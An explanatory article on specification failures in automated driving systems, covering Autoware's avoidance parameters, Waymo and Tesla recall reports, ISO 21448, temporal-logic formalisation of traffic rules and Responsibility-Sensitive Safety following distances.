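# Specification failures in self-driving vehicles: where programmed behaviour departs from what people intend

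## What it means for a self-driving vehicle to be wrongly specified

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. The term excludes systems that only help a driver steer or brake. The industry's scale runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation, anywhere). Systems at level 3 and above count as ADSs, and those at level 4 and above must also cope without human help when something goes wrong. Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several American cities, are level 4.

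The specification of an ADS is everything that defines what the vehicle should do, including written requirements, rules, parameters, cost weights and maps, as well as rewards and training examples where engineers train a component instead of programming it. A specification failure is harmful or unwanted behaviour that results from the specification itself rather than from a broken part or a coding error. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) gives a mild example from the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh, who often got stuck behind a stalled self-driving car in San Francisco. Its programmers had told it to avoid contact with moving objects, and it was avoiding something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind.

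One part of the specification, the operational design domain, defines where the rest applies: the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is approved to drive. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) observes that most systems being considered for deployment depend on defining this domain carefully, because specifying appropriate behaviour is intractable without it.

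### A parked van, stage by stage

Suppose a delivery van stands at the kerb of a two-way street, partly in the lane. Most driving software handles this in a chain of stages. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) lists them: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Each stage has hundreds of adjustable parameters, and Apollo, a system from the Chinese company Baidu, has more than 1,100 in all. Commercial operators mostly keep their settings private, but the open-source system Autoware publishes its own. Its *Avoidance module for static objects* gives the default values for this situation.

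Perception software detects what is around the vehicle by grouping raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into objects and giving each one a class. Autoware has no class for vans, so it has to label a van as a car, a truck or, if the evidence is poor, "unknown". The label matters because the designers set many parameters separately for each class. The planned path must leave a gap of at least 0.7 metres beside a parked car or truck, but the minimum for an "unknown" object is minus 0.2 metres, presumably so that doubtful detections do not block the road.

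Prediction forecasts how those objects will move. For the van, it needs to establish whether the van will stay put, and being stationary is not enough evidence, since a van waiting at a red light is stationary too. Autoware's developers acknowledge that their software cannot yet distinguish parked vehicles from waiting ones, so they use position as a proxy. A vehicle counts as moving once it has exceeded 1.0 metre per second for more than a second. The software never passes one that has been stationary for less than three seconds. It then measures how far the vehicle is from the centre of the lane (the threshold is 1.0 metre) and how far it has pulled over, as a fraction of how far it could have (0.8). If it is still unclear whether the van is parked, a traffic light within 100 metres ahead of it counts against passing. These rules are part of Autoware's planning software, but they serve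 as a forecast, and each number is a designer's assumption about how people usually park.

Planning determines the vehicle's own movement. The 0.7-metre gap leaves room for doors to open and people to climb out. A further 0.3 metres is desirable, but the software may omit it on a narrow road. One setting can determine whether the vehicle goes round the van at all. The path may enter the opposite lane if the setting allows it, but when only same-direction lanes are allowed, Autoware's tuning guide shows the vehicle stopping behind whatever it cannot fit past.

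Even passenger comfort enters here, through a limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The distance *d* that the vehicle needs for a sideways shift *l* at speed *v* under jerk limit *j* is

$$d = 4v\left(\frac{l}{2j}\right)^{1/3}$$

At 30 km/h, a vehicle needs about 52 metres of road to move 1.5 metres sideways under the gentle default jerk limit of 0.2 m/s³, and about 30 metres under the sharpest limit the designers permit, 1.0 m/s³. If a van comes into view 40 metres ahead, the vehicle can pass it under the sharpest limit but not under the default, so whether it can pass depends on how much discomfort somebody decided to tolerate.

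Control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. No controller follows a speed profile exactly, so the designers added a buffer of 0.56 metres per second to allow for the error. They also had to choose what the vehicle does when comfortable braking is too weak. By default, it keeps slowing within the comfort limits and, according to the documentation, may fail to stop before the obstacle. A separate stopping module handles some of the remaining cases. When an object crosses the vehicle's path, Autoware compares the times at which the two will occupy the same patch of road, assuming its own vehicle holds a constant speed, and stops if those times are too close.

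### Three questions to ask of a failure

Now suppose the vehicle scrapes the van, or waits behind it for ten minutes. Three questions separate the possible explanations:

1. Did the vehicle perceive the scene correctly?
2. Did the software do what its specification required?
3. Did the specification match what people wanted?

A pure specification failure occurs when a self-driving vehicle perceives its surroundings correctly and its software follows its rules, but people still do not want the result. By contrast, a dead camera is a sensor fault, and mistaking a van for open road is a perception error. If the vehicle perceives the van correctly but the software then departs from its own rules, the fault is a coding error. Engineers call the check against specification failures validation, which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sums up as "did I build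 the right system?"

One repair to Autoware's van-passing software addresses an example of each of the last two. According to *fix(avoidance): improve avoidance safety check logic*, on GitHub, the software sometimes failed to react to a vehicle in the next lane when the lights turned green, because its safety check covered only moving objects. The code did what the developers had asked, but they had overlooked that a stopped vehicle can start moving. The same repair also deals with paths that began slightly too close to the vehicle. The specification for those paths was correct, but a calculation error had produced 0.9997 where 1.0 was required.

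The closest real-world example of a pure specification failure is probably a Waymo vehicle's response to a flooded road. On April 20, 2026, the empty vehicle came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its perception worked, since it detected water that might be impassable, but it only slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems and filed a recall report, which explains a safety defect and its remedy to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that on faster roads the vehicle "may slow but not stop" for such water. Waymo left the field for the cause empty, so a coding error is possible, but the wording seems to describe a designed response.

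Many other cases are mixed. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo vehicles drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone, so the cause may have been a bad ranking, a perception error, or both. In May 2024, a Waymo vehicle hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley only because four conditions coincided, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024): the map lacked a hard road edge by the pole, the perception system had given the pole a low "damage score" (apparently an estimate of how much a collision would matter), the pole stood in the intended path, and nothing else nearby gave the vehicle a reason to steer clear. The missing edge violated Waymo's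 own mapping requirements, so it was an execution error. The low score looks more like a misjudged weight, but Waymo did not report whether a person had set it or a model had learned it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) likewise finds both repeated misclassification and disabled emergency braking in the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### The semantic gap

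*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines the semantic gap as the difference between the functionality people intend and the functionality the specification states. Intentions are implicit and ambiguous, and they cover more than any explicit text does. All complex products have this gap to some degree, but Burton and colleagues attribute its severity in autonomous systems to the open environment, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of judgement from people to machines.

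A city street is an open environment because nobody can list in advance everything that will turn up on it, and the list keeps changing, partly because people change how they behave around automated vehicles. The system is complex because no single type of sensor is enough, so the software has to merge several imperfect streams of data and guess what other road users intend. The transfer of judgement may be the hardest to see from outside. In a conventional car, the driver decides on the spot whether to enter a flooded road, so the carmaker doesn't have to specify that decision. Without a driver, the specification has to cover every situation, including those with no completely safe option.

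Machine learning lets engineers show the system examples instead of writing rules, but Burton and colleagues argue that this moves the specification problem without removing it. Engineers no longer have to write down the intended behaviour, but must instead demonstrate that the learned behaviour meets the intent, with less to inspect. For example, a network may give an 83% probability that a patch of an image contains a pedestrian, then give 26% for a human and 67% for a road sign in the next frame, even though the two frames look the same to a human eye.

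All the known ways of narrowing the gap between programmed and intended behaviour have drawbacks. A company can restrict the operational design domain, add redundant sensors and cross-checks, keep a safety driver aboard, or have the vehicle pull over when a situation is ambiguous. Redundancy is expensive and requires more components, while the other measures sacrifice part of the vehicle's purpose. Waymo responded to the flood the same day by restricting where its vehicles could drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads with an elevated risk of flooding while it worked on a final remedy.

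### What ISO 21448 covers

Car safety engineering long concentrated on malfunction. Its main standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems and assumes that the function would be safe if everything worked. ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. ISO (2022) divides the causes of these hazards into two kinds. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when some condition on the road triggers it. ISO's examples are a cruise control that gets too close to the car in front because its rule on following distance is incomplete, and a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the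 specification omits it.

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, work through a hypothetical case that could continue the van example. An automated vehicle approaches a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The automated vehicle keeps to its lane, travelling too fast to stop in time. In their analysis, the insufficiency is that nobody specified that hidden areas can contain people, and the pedestrian is only the trigger. To fix this, the specification must first include hidden areas and require a response to the people who may be in them. If the system learns from data, its training set must also contain labelled hidden areas. The diagnosis is the same whether the vehicle runs on hand-written rules or neural networks.

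The standard's term "intended functionality" is easy to misread. Burton and colleagues use it for what people have in mind, whereas ISO defines it as "specified functionality", what the developer wrote down, and adds that this may differ from what a driver expects. The standard also focuses on hazards, meaning potential sources of harm. A car waiting behind a plastic bag is a specification failure by the definition above, but it falls largely outside the standard unless the wait endangers someone.

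### Six kinds of gap

Specifications depart from intentions in a fairly small number of ways.

| Kind of gap | What is wrong with the specification |
|---|---|
| Missing case | It has no category or response for a situation that occurs on the road |
| Wrong assumption | It relies on a belief about the world or other road users that turns out false |
| Wrong threshold | It puts the switch between two responses, or the weight of a cost, at a bad value |
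| Wrong priority | When two rules conflict, it gives up the one that matters more |
| Wrong fallback | Its response to doubt, failure or a crash adds to the danger |
| Wrong learned objective | Its rewards or examples train the system towards something its designers did not mean |

Autoware's developers document two gaps in the module. It recognises parked vehicles by their position, so the car cannot get past a vehicle that has broken down in the middle of the lane unless an optional setting for ambiguous vehicles is enabled or a human operator intervenes. The module also has no response if an oncoming vehicle appears after the car has begun to pull out.

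A wrong assumption differs in that the specification covers the situation but misrepresents it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for software in general, between requirements that leave out part of what people want and models that misrepresent the world. In December 2023, a Waymo vehicle in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards and at an angle, so that it did not follow the tow truck's path. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the system may have wrongly predicted the pickup's motion. Minutes later, a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Vehicles that share a specification can repeat the same mistake whenever the situation recurs, whereas human drivers misjudge unusual situations individually.

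Feng and colleagues describe a failure involving a braking threshold in LAV, an open-source system that won a driving competition in 2021. In LAV, a neural network estimates the probability that the car should brake, and a line of code orders full braking whenever the estimate exceeds 0.1. On a simulated roundabout, a red truck at a certain angle looked enough like a red traffic light to raise the estimate to about 0.2. The car stopped suddenly in the roundabout, where another driver could have run into it.

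Priorities and thresholds overlap, since software that adds up penalties uses weights to rank them. In the clearer cases, the vehicle had already responded to the right thing and then overrode that response. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes such a defect, in which vehicles that had stopped for school buses set off again before the red lights stopped flashing. When a vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip, a fallback should bring it to a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian it had already struck.

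A learned objective can go wrong in two ways. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) distinguishes the objective designers intend, the one they build into training, and the one that best describes what the trained system does. A bad reward makes the second differ from the first. But even when training rewards exactly the right behaviour, the system can still pursue something else in new conditions. Strictly, only the bad reward is a mistake in the specification. Training examples are also part of the specification, though, and if they fit both the intended objective and an unintended one, they leave open which one the system will learn. Gadd, in *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour*, groups incomplete training scenarios with incomplete rulebooks for much the same reason.

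### Can every error be called a specification error?

A sceptic can object that this definition is wide enough to cover every failure. If a vehicle missed a pedestrian at dusk, one could say the specification should have demanded a better detector or forbidden driving at dusk. If a programmer made a mistake, one could say it should have required a test that would catch the mistake. Because every specification is incomplete, any crash can be blamed on a requirement that was left out.

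This argument has some merit. ISO grants that one could interpret the insufficiencies covered by its newer standard as systematic faults of the familiar kind, but it keeps them separate because they require different measures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) usefully adds that incompleteness alone does not make a specification unsafe, and that investigators have to trace a failure to specification, learning, execution or their interaction before they blame the objective.

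Feng and colleagues do such tracing by replaying an accident in simulation and changing one thing at a time. LAV drives through the roundabout when the red truck is removed. It also drives through with the truck present if the braking threshold is raised from 0.1 to 0.5, but raising the speed limit in its settings from 35 to 50 km/h makes no difference. These results show that the braking threshold mattered, but not that 0.5 is the right value, because a car that ignores every estimate below 0.5 may also ignore some real red lights. The network also still confuses a truck with a traffic light.

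The label "wrongly specified" is therefore worth keeping where it changes what somebody does next. A broken sensor needs replacing, and a coding error needs a patch that restores the behaviour everyone had already agreed on. Neither would help with the flooded road, nor would a better water detector, since the vehicle had detected the water. Someone at Waymo had to decide what a car should do when it detects a flooded road. Waymo did not, and perhaps could not, separate the causes of the construction zone failures in its filing, and its new software changes both how the vehicle recognises the zones and how it prioritises them over other hazards.

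## Turning traffic law and good driving into rules a machine can follow

Traffic law and official driving advice already settle much of what an ADS should do, so they are the natural starting point for its specification. But they were written for people. Abeywickrama and colleagues list the obstacles for engineers: frequent exceptions, rules that conflict in some contexts, and open-ended guidance that readers have to interpret. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) point out that the rules rely on vague concepts such as "maintaining safe distance", whereas software works with positions, speeds and accelerations.

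According to *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020), some of this vagueness lets courts decide cases on thin evidence, because the law doesn't depend on exact measurements that nobody could have taken at the time. An automated vehicle records the traffic around it, so its records can supply those measurements, which makes an exact rule useful.

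### From a sentence to a formula

Maierhofer and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, turn a traffic rule into a formula in four steps. First, they collect everything that bears on the rule: the German road traffic regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (a 1968 treaty on which many countries base their traffic law), court decisions and lawyers' advice. Second, they restate the rule in exact but ordinary language, including when it applies, so that lawyers can check it. Third, they define its terms as predicates, statements that are true or false at any given moment, such as "car A is in the same lane as car B". Finally, they join the predicates into a formula.

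Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, follow a similar procedure for the UK Highway Code. They first split each rule into clauses, because one rule can easily need five to ten separate checks. They then turn each clause into a question about what the vehicle did.

To express time, the formula needs temporal logic, which adds operators to ordinary logic: **G** means "at every moment from now on", **F** means "at some later moment" and **O** means "at some earlier moment". *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) used the basic version, linear temporal logic, for a set of rules on dual carriageways. Linear temporal logic can put events in order but cannot state how long anything lasts. Metric temporal logic attaches a time interval to each operator, so that **F**₍₀,₄₎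 can mean "within four seconds".

It is easy to measure the wrong thing. Rule 162 of the Highway Code tells drivers to make sure that the road is "sufficiently clear ahead" before overtaking. Harper and colleagues analysed a video in which a human driver pulled out on an apparently empty road, then had to drop back when a car hidden by a dip and a slight bend appeared about six seconds later. They conclude that the right measurement was how far the driver could see. A check based on the more obvious measurement, the distance to the nearest detected oncoming vehicle, would have allowed the overtake because the car was still hidden when the driver pulled out.

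### "Do not cut in", worked through

Rule 163 tells a driver who has overtaken to return to the left-hand lane "as soon as you can but do not cut in". Harper and colleagues describe the return by its clearance, meaning the gap to the overtaken vehicle when the car starts to move back, and by its steering angle. They took measurements for this clause from the video but did not code it as a complete check. A simple version that ignores the angle needs one distance and a few predicates:

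- *g* is the gap in metres from the car's rear bumper to the front of the overtaken vehicle.
- *r* is true when the car begins to cross back to the left.
- *o* is true while any part of the car is in the oncoming lane.
- *h* is true when the car is wholly in the left lane again.

A first attempt at "do not cut in" might be

$$\mathbf{G}\,(r \rightarrow g \ge d)$$

where the arrow means "if ... then". At every moment, if the car begins to move back, the gap must be at least *d* metres. This already contains a mistake. The driver in the video gave up the overtake and returned behind the other vehicle, where *g* is negative, so the formula would condemn the safest thing to do. It needs an exception, *b*, for a car that is wholly behind the vehicle it meant to pass. "As soon as you can" needs one too, *e*, for a car that is going on to pass a second vehicle or has no room on the left. With ∧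 for "and" and ¬ for "not", the two halves of the clause become

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((r \wedge \neg b) \rightarrow g \ge d\big)$$

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((o \wedge g \ge d \wedge \neg e) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,T]}\,h\big)$$

The second formula requires a car to be fully back within *T* seconds if it is still out when the gap is already big enough. The formulas replace the vague words with *d* and *T*, but Rule 163 doesn't specify a value for either.

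Suppose the car is doing 40 mph and the van it has passed is doing 30. A cautious engineer could set *d* to the van's full stopping distance, much as Harper and colleagues do for the neighbouring advice not to get too close before pulling out. They fitted a formula to the Highway Code's table of stopping distances, with speed *v* in mph and the result in metres:

$$SD = 0.300v + (0.058 - 0.011v + 0.015v^2)$$

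The first term is the distance a driver covers while reacting, and the bracket is the braking distance. At 30 mph these are 9 and 13 metres, so *d* is about 22 metres. A second engineer could reply that the car in front cannot stop instantly either. If both vehicles brake equally well, the van needs only its reaction distance, so *d* is 9 metres.

Suppose both engineers set *T* to 4 seconds and the sideways move back takes 2.5 seconds. The gap grows by about 4.5 metres each second.

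| Gap when the car starts to move back | Verdict if *d* = 22 m | Verdict if *d* = 9 m |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | Fails: cuts in | Passes |
| 23 m | Passes | Fails: moves back too late |

At these speeds, no return to the lane satisfies both engineers. Waiting for the gap to grow from 15 to 22 metres adds its own risk, because it keeps the car in the oncoming lane for another 1.6 seconds, or 29 metres of road. If an oncoming car appears, cutting in may be the best option left, so the engineers have to decide which rule should give way.

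### One overtake, three verdicts

Harper and colleagues found a similar split in simulation when they tested the clause about a clear road ahead. A car travelling at 25 mph passed a parked vehicle while another car approached at the same speed from one of three starting distances. The first run was safe, in the second the cars came within a metre of each other, and the third ended in a head-on collision. They then compared the distance available at the start with the distance that a "relaxed", "nominal" or "aggressive" overtake would need. These styles differ in how much clearance the car leaves and how sharply it steers.

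| Run | Distance available | Relaxed | Nominal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 76.43 m | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Near miss | 58.33 m | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Collision | 35.63 m | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The car followed the same roughly nominal path in every run, so the verdicts that assume a nominal overtake are the right ones. An aggressive overtake needs only 40.02 metres, so a checker that assumes this style approves a manoeuvre that nearly killed someone. A checker that assumes a relaxed overtake rejects the run in which nothing went wrong. Outside testers often cannot see which style the car has planned, so they have to assume one. They also cannot check whether the car follows the advice to use mirrors and glance into the blind spot unless the software reports which areas the car checked and in what order.

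### How much of the law researchers have formalised

The Highway Code has several hundred rules. Harper and colleagues turned a single clause of one rule into a working check in simulation, and tried four related checks of stopping distance on the video. The Munich group went further in its 2020 paper, setting out nine motorway rules and testing eight of them on more than 2,500 recorded trajectories. Each trajectory lasts several seconds, and most come from human traffic on German motorways.

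Only about 37% of the vehicles obeyed all eight rules. About 78% kept to the speed limit, 63% kept a safe distance and 95% avoided unnecessary braking. Every vehicle obeyed three of the rules, but this is weak evidence because none of them stopped, reversed or met a traffic jam that called for an emergency lane. **G** is also strict, since one lapse at any point in a recording counts as a violation.

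The safe distance depends on the speeds *v* of the two vehicles, their hardest braking *a*, and the rear vehicle's reaction time *t*:

$$d_{safe} = \frac{v_{rear}^2}{2a_{rear}} - \frac{v_{front}^2}{2a_{front}} + v_{rear}\,t$$

The Munich researchers set the reaction time *t* to 0.3 seconds, which suits a computer. With their braking values (10.0 m/s² for the rear vehicle and 10.5 for the front one), two vehicles at 108 km/h need only 11 metres between them, compared with 32 metres if the reaction time is one second. The rule that 37% of drivers failed was therefore lenient, and the share would presumably be larger with a human reaction time.

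These rules also use "cut in" differently from the Highway Code. In the German formalisation, a vehicle cuts in whenever it straddles two lanes and heads into another vehicle's lane, whatever the gap between them. The vehicle behind must then restore the safe distance within 3 seconds. An engineer who reused this definition for Rule 163 would forbid every return to the left after overtaking.

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, added five rules for junctions and tested them on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users. Nearly all drivers in the recordings gave way correctly. But the rules omit much of what makes junctions difficult: pedestrians, cyclists, police signals and obstructed views.

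Besides judging single manoeuvres, formal rules can be used to find traffic rules that conflict. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes doing this by splitting each rule into a spatial and a temporal part, then running several rules side by side. Formalising rules by hand is slow and takes people who know both law and logic, so *TR2MTL* (2024) uses a language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of the field, cites *TR2MTL* and a system in which a language model retrieves regulations and reasons about them when deciding how to drive.

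Language models could considerably speed up the writing of formulas. But Rule 163 doesn't give a value for *d*, so a model must either leave it blank or make up a number. Someone also has to check that the formula means the same as the sentence, and Harper and colleagues found no way to do that except manual review. A fluent translation with a plausible number may be harder to review than one with a blank.

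### When law and custom part: Tesla's rolling stops

The Munich group's stop sign rule shows how strict a literal reading can be. Before passing the stop line, a car must stand still for at least 3 seconds with the line less than a metre ahead. "Still" means no faster than 0.1 metres per second. A driver who stops for two seconds breaks the rule, as does one who stops a metre and a half back and then drives on. About 90% of the recorded vehicles complied, which the researchers consider low because most of those vehicles never passed a stop sign. Most violators rolled through slowly, though some stopped on the line or just past it.

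Tesla programmed its cars to do what those drivers did. On October 20, 2020, it released an update to a limited group of owners testing "Full Self-Driving (Beta)". This is a driver-assistance system, so it falls outside the definition of an ADS, but the case is unusually clear because the company had to write its rule down. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car would pass an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign, without stopping if seven conditions held:

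1. The function was enabled in the system's profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
6. It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
7. Every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

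The car then went through at between 0.1 and 5.6 mph. If any condition was not met, it came to a complete stop. Nothing in the system was broken, and Tesla described the feature in the section of the form for the cause of the defect. The company met NHTSA on January 10 and 19, 2022, decided on a recall on January 20, and filed the report a week later. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and a software update disabled the function. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function.

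There is a reasonable argument for driving like this. People expect other drivers to follow custom as well as law, so a car that obeys every rule to the letter will sometimes surprise them. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports evidence that hesitant automated vehicles and unexpected manoeuvres create risk. One respondent to a British government consultation feared that overcautious vehicles would provoke human drivers into aggression. Tesla's seven conditions also required more care than many people take at an empty junction.

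NHTSA's (2022) acknowledgement of the recall stated that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash, and the absence of crashes so far did not change that. Green Car Reports' *Tesla vehicles recalled for rolling past stop signs* noted that rolling stops also violate most state laws.

NHTSA probably had the better case. The fourth and fifth conditions concern only the people and cars that the system detected. A full stop gives it time to notice somebody it missed, and adds only a few seconds. "Relevant" and "sufficient" are as vague as anything in the Highway Code, and the recall report gives no thresholds for them. The argument from custom is stronger where following the law literally makes a car slow down or stop unnecessarily in moving traffic. Even there, Maierhofer and colleagues expect that automated vehicles can often obey the rules without disturbing the flow,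 because they react faster than people.

### The "careful and competent" driver

A legislature can avoid both the formula and the custom by naming a standard of driving and leaving the details open. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, dated May 20, 2024 (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026), does this. The government may authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if the vehicle can travel autonomously "safely and legally". In judging safety, the transport secretary must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. The Act requires the government to write that statement so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will make British roads safer overall. The "careful and competent" standard comes from existing law, which uses it to judge human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's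 *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

The statement is still a draft. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on June 17, proposes ten principles. Vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, keep control, respond to hazards proactively, adapt to road and weather conditions, and behave predictably. They should improve safety for all road users, interact safely with vulnerable people and with emergency services, stay within their design limits, and suit the territory where they operate.

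The consultation closed on September 9, 2026. Both Houses of Parliament must still approve the final statement before it takes effect, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*. A separate permit scheme for passenger services is further ahead. Lightwood (2026) announced the regulations on April 23 in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*. But the London Assembly Transport Committee found that no driverless passenger service had launched in London by October.

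Officials asked the public and the industry to define careful and competent driving but got no clear definition. Respondents named behaviours such as smooth control and anticipating hazards. Members of the public in government workshops gave the standard moderate support but often found the phrase ambiguous. When asked to describe a standard higher than careful and competent, respondents named many of the same behaviours, which is one reason the department set the standard at "equivalent". It also wanted to match a draft United Nations regulation that uses nearly the same words. Some respondents considered the standard unambitious for machines that never get tired or drunk.

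### What a broad standard gains and loses

Broad principles can cover situations that their drafters did not think of. A flooded road falls under the principle on road and weather conditions, and a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van falls under the one on hazards. A developer could not defend a vehicle that drove into deep water by pointing out that no rule mentioned it. They would also find it harder to exploit the exact wording of a principle than that of a rule that permits any gap above 9 metres.

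But the breadth helps the regulator more than the engineer. Draft principle 3 calls for "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action", which no planner can compute. Someone at the company still has to decide how deep is too deep. Others can use the principle only to judge that decision, often after the vehicle has acted on it, and two examiners may disagree just as the two engineers did about *d*.

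A numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, would in theory be easier to check. The department rejected one because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically meaningful results, the right human benchmark is hard to choose, and the government has to decide before collision figures are available. It proposes to assess behaviour instead, assuming that fewer people will be hurt if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers. That is plausible, but a vehicle can drive perfectly in a test and still fail in a situation the test did not include.

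Regulators are trying to make the standard more concrete by borrowing from driving tests. Britain's driving test agency has adapted its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as one skilled enough to enter the national training programme for driving examiners. This lets testers compare the vehicle with a human driver, though it relies on the examiner's judgement where the Munich group would use a formula.

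Precise rules and a broad standard can work together, and the British draft already combines them to some extent, since its first principle brings in the whole Highway Code. Formal rules can catch clear breaches across thousands of simulated trips, while the broad standard covers what they leave out. However, the draft does not supply numerical limits. "Do not cut in" will apply to every authorised vehicle, but unless the regulator publishes a minimum gap, each developer will have to choose its own.

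## Deciding what the vehicle may assume about other road users

How big a gap is safe depends on what the other driver might do next, and a car cannot guard against everything. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides, has nowhere to go if a neighbour swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that the only way to rule this out "amounts to staying in the parking lot". *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) likewise calls avoiding every situation in which others could cause a collision "neither meaningful nor possible". The same problem arises on a quiet street. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) observe in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that treating every parked car as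 if it hid a child about to run out would cause permanent gridlock.

Human drivers rely on reasonable assumptions about other road users, and the law allows this. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, requires drivers to take reasonable care, not to guard against the worst imaginable behaviour. An automated driving system needs the same assumptions in its specification, expressed as numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors at Mobileye, a driving technology company, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as a way to specify them. RSS formalises five rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, take care where you cannot see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

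### The following distance, term by term

The first rule gives the best-known formula. Two cars drive in the same lane, the rear one at speed $v_r$ and the front one at $v_f$, and neither ever reverses. The designers agree to guard against the case where the front car suddenly brakes at $a_{front}$, the hardest braking they consider reasonable. In this case, the rear car accelerates at $a_{accel}$ throughout its response time $\rho$, then brakes at no less than $a_{rear}$.

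A car that brakes steadily covers its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration, before it stops. The rest is addition:

- During the response time the rear car covers $v_r\rho$ at its original speed.
- Its acceleration adds $\frac{1}{2}a_{accel}\rho^2$.
- It is now travelling at $v_r + \rho a_{accel}$, and needs $(v_r + \rho a_{accel})^2 / 2a_{rear}$ to stop.
- The front car moves on by $v_f^2 / 2a_{front}$ before it stops, and the rear car can use that stretch of road too.

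The minimum gap is therefore

$$d_{min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{accel}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a_{accel})^2}{2a_{rear}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{front}}$$

or zero if this comes out negative. It is the Munich group's safe distance with an allowance for a car that is speeding up when the trouble starts.

Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² in that time, and the front car may brake at 8 m/s².

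| Term | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Response time at original speed | 10.0 m | 10.0 m |
| Extra from accelerating | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Braking from 21 m/s | 55.1 m | 36.75 m |
| Minus the front car's braking distance | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
| Minimum gap | about 40 m | 22 m |

The gap nearly halves only because the designers have committed their own car to braking harder; the assumption about the other driver has not changed. The Munich group's values would allow the same two cars to drive 7 metres apart.

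### What the proof covers

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than $d_{min}$. The rear car may then accelerate at no more than $a_{accel}$ until the response time is over, after which it must brake at $a_{rear}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it is standing still in a dangerous situation, it must not set off.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is an induction over dangerous episodes. Each episode begins when the gap stops being safe, at which point the rear car still has just enough room to stop. It ends when the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped, and the next episode begins under the same condition. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm the result for movement along the lane. A car surrounded by others can apply the rule to each of them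 separately and obey the strictest limit.

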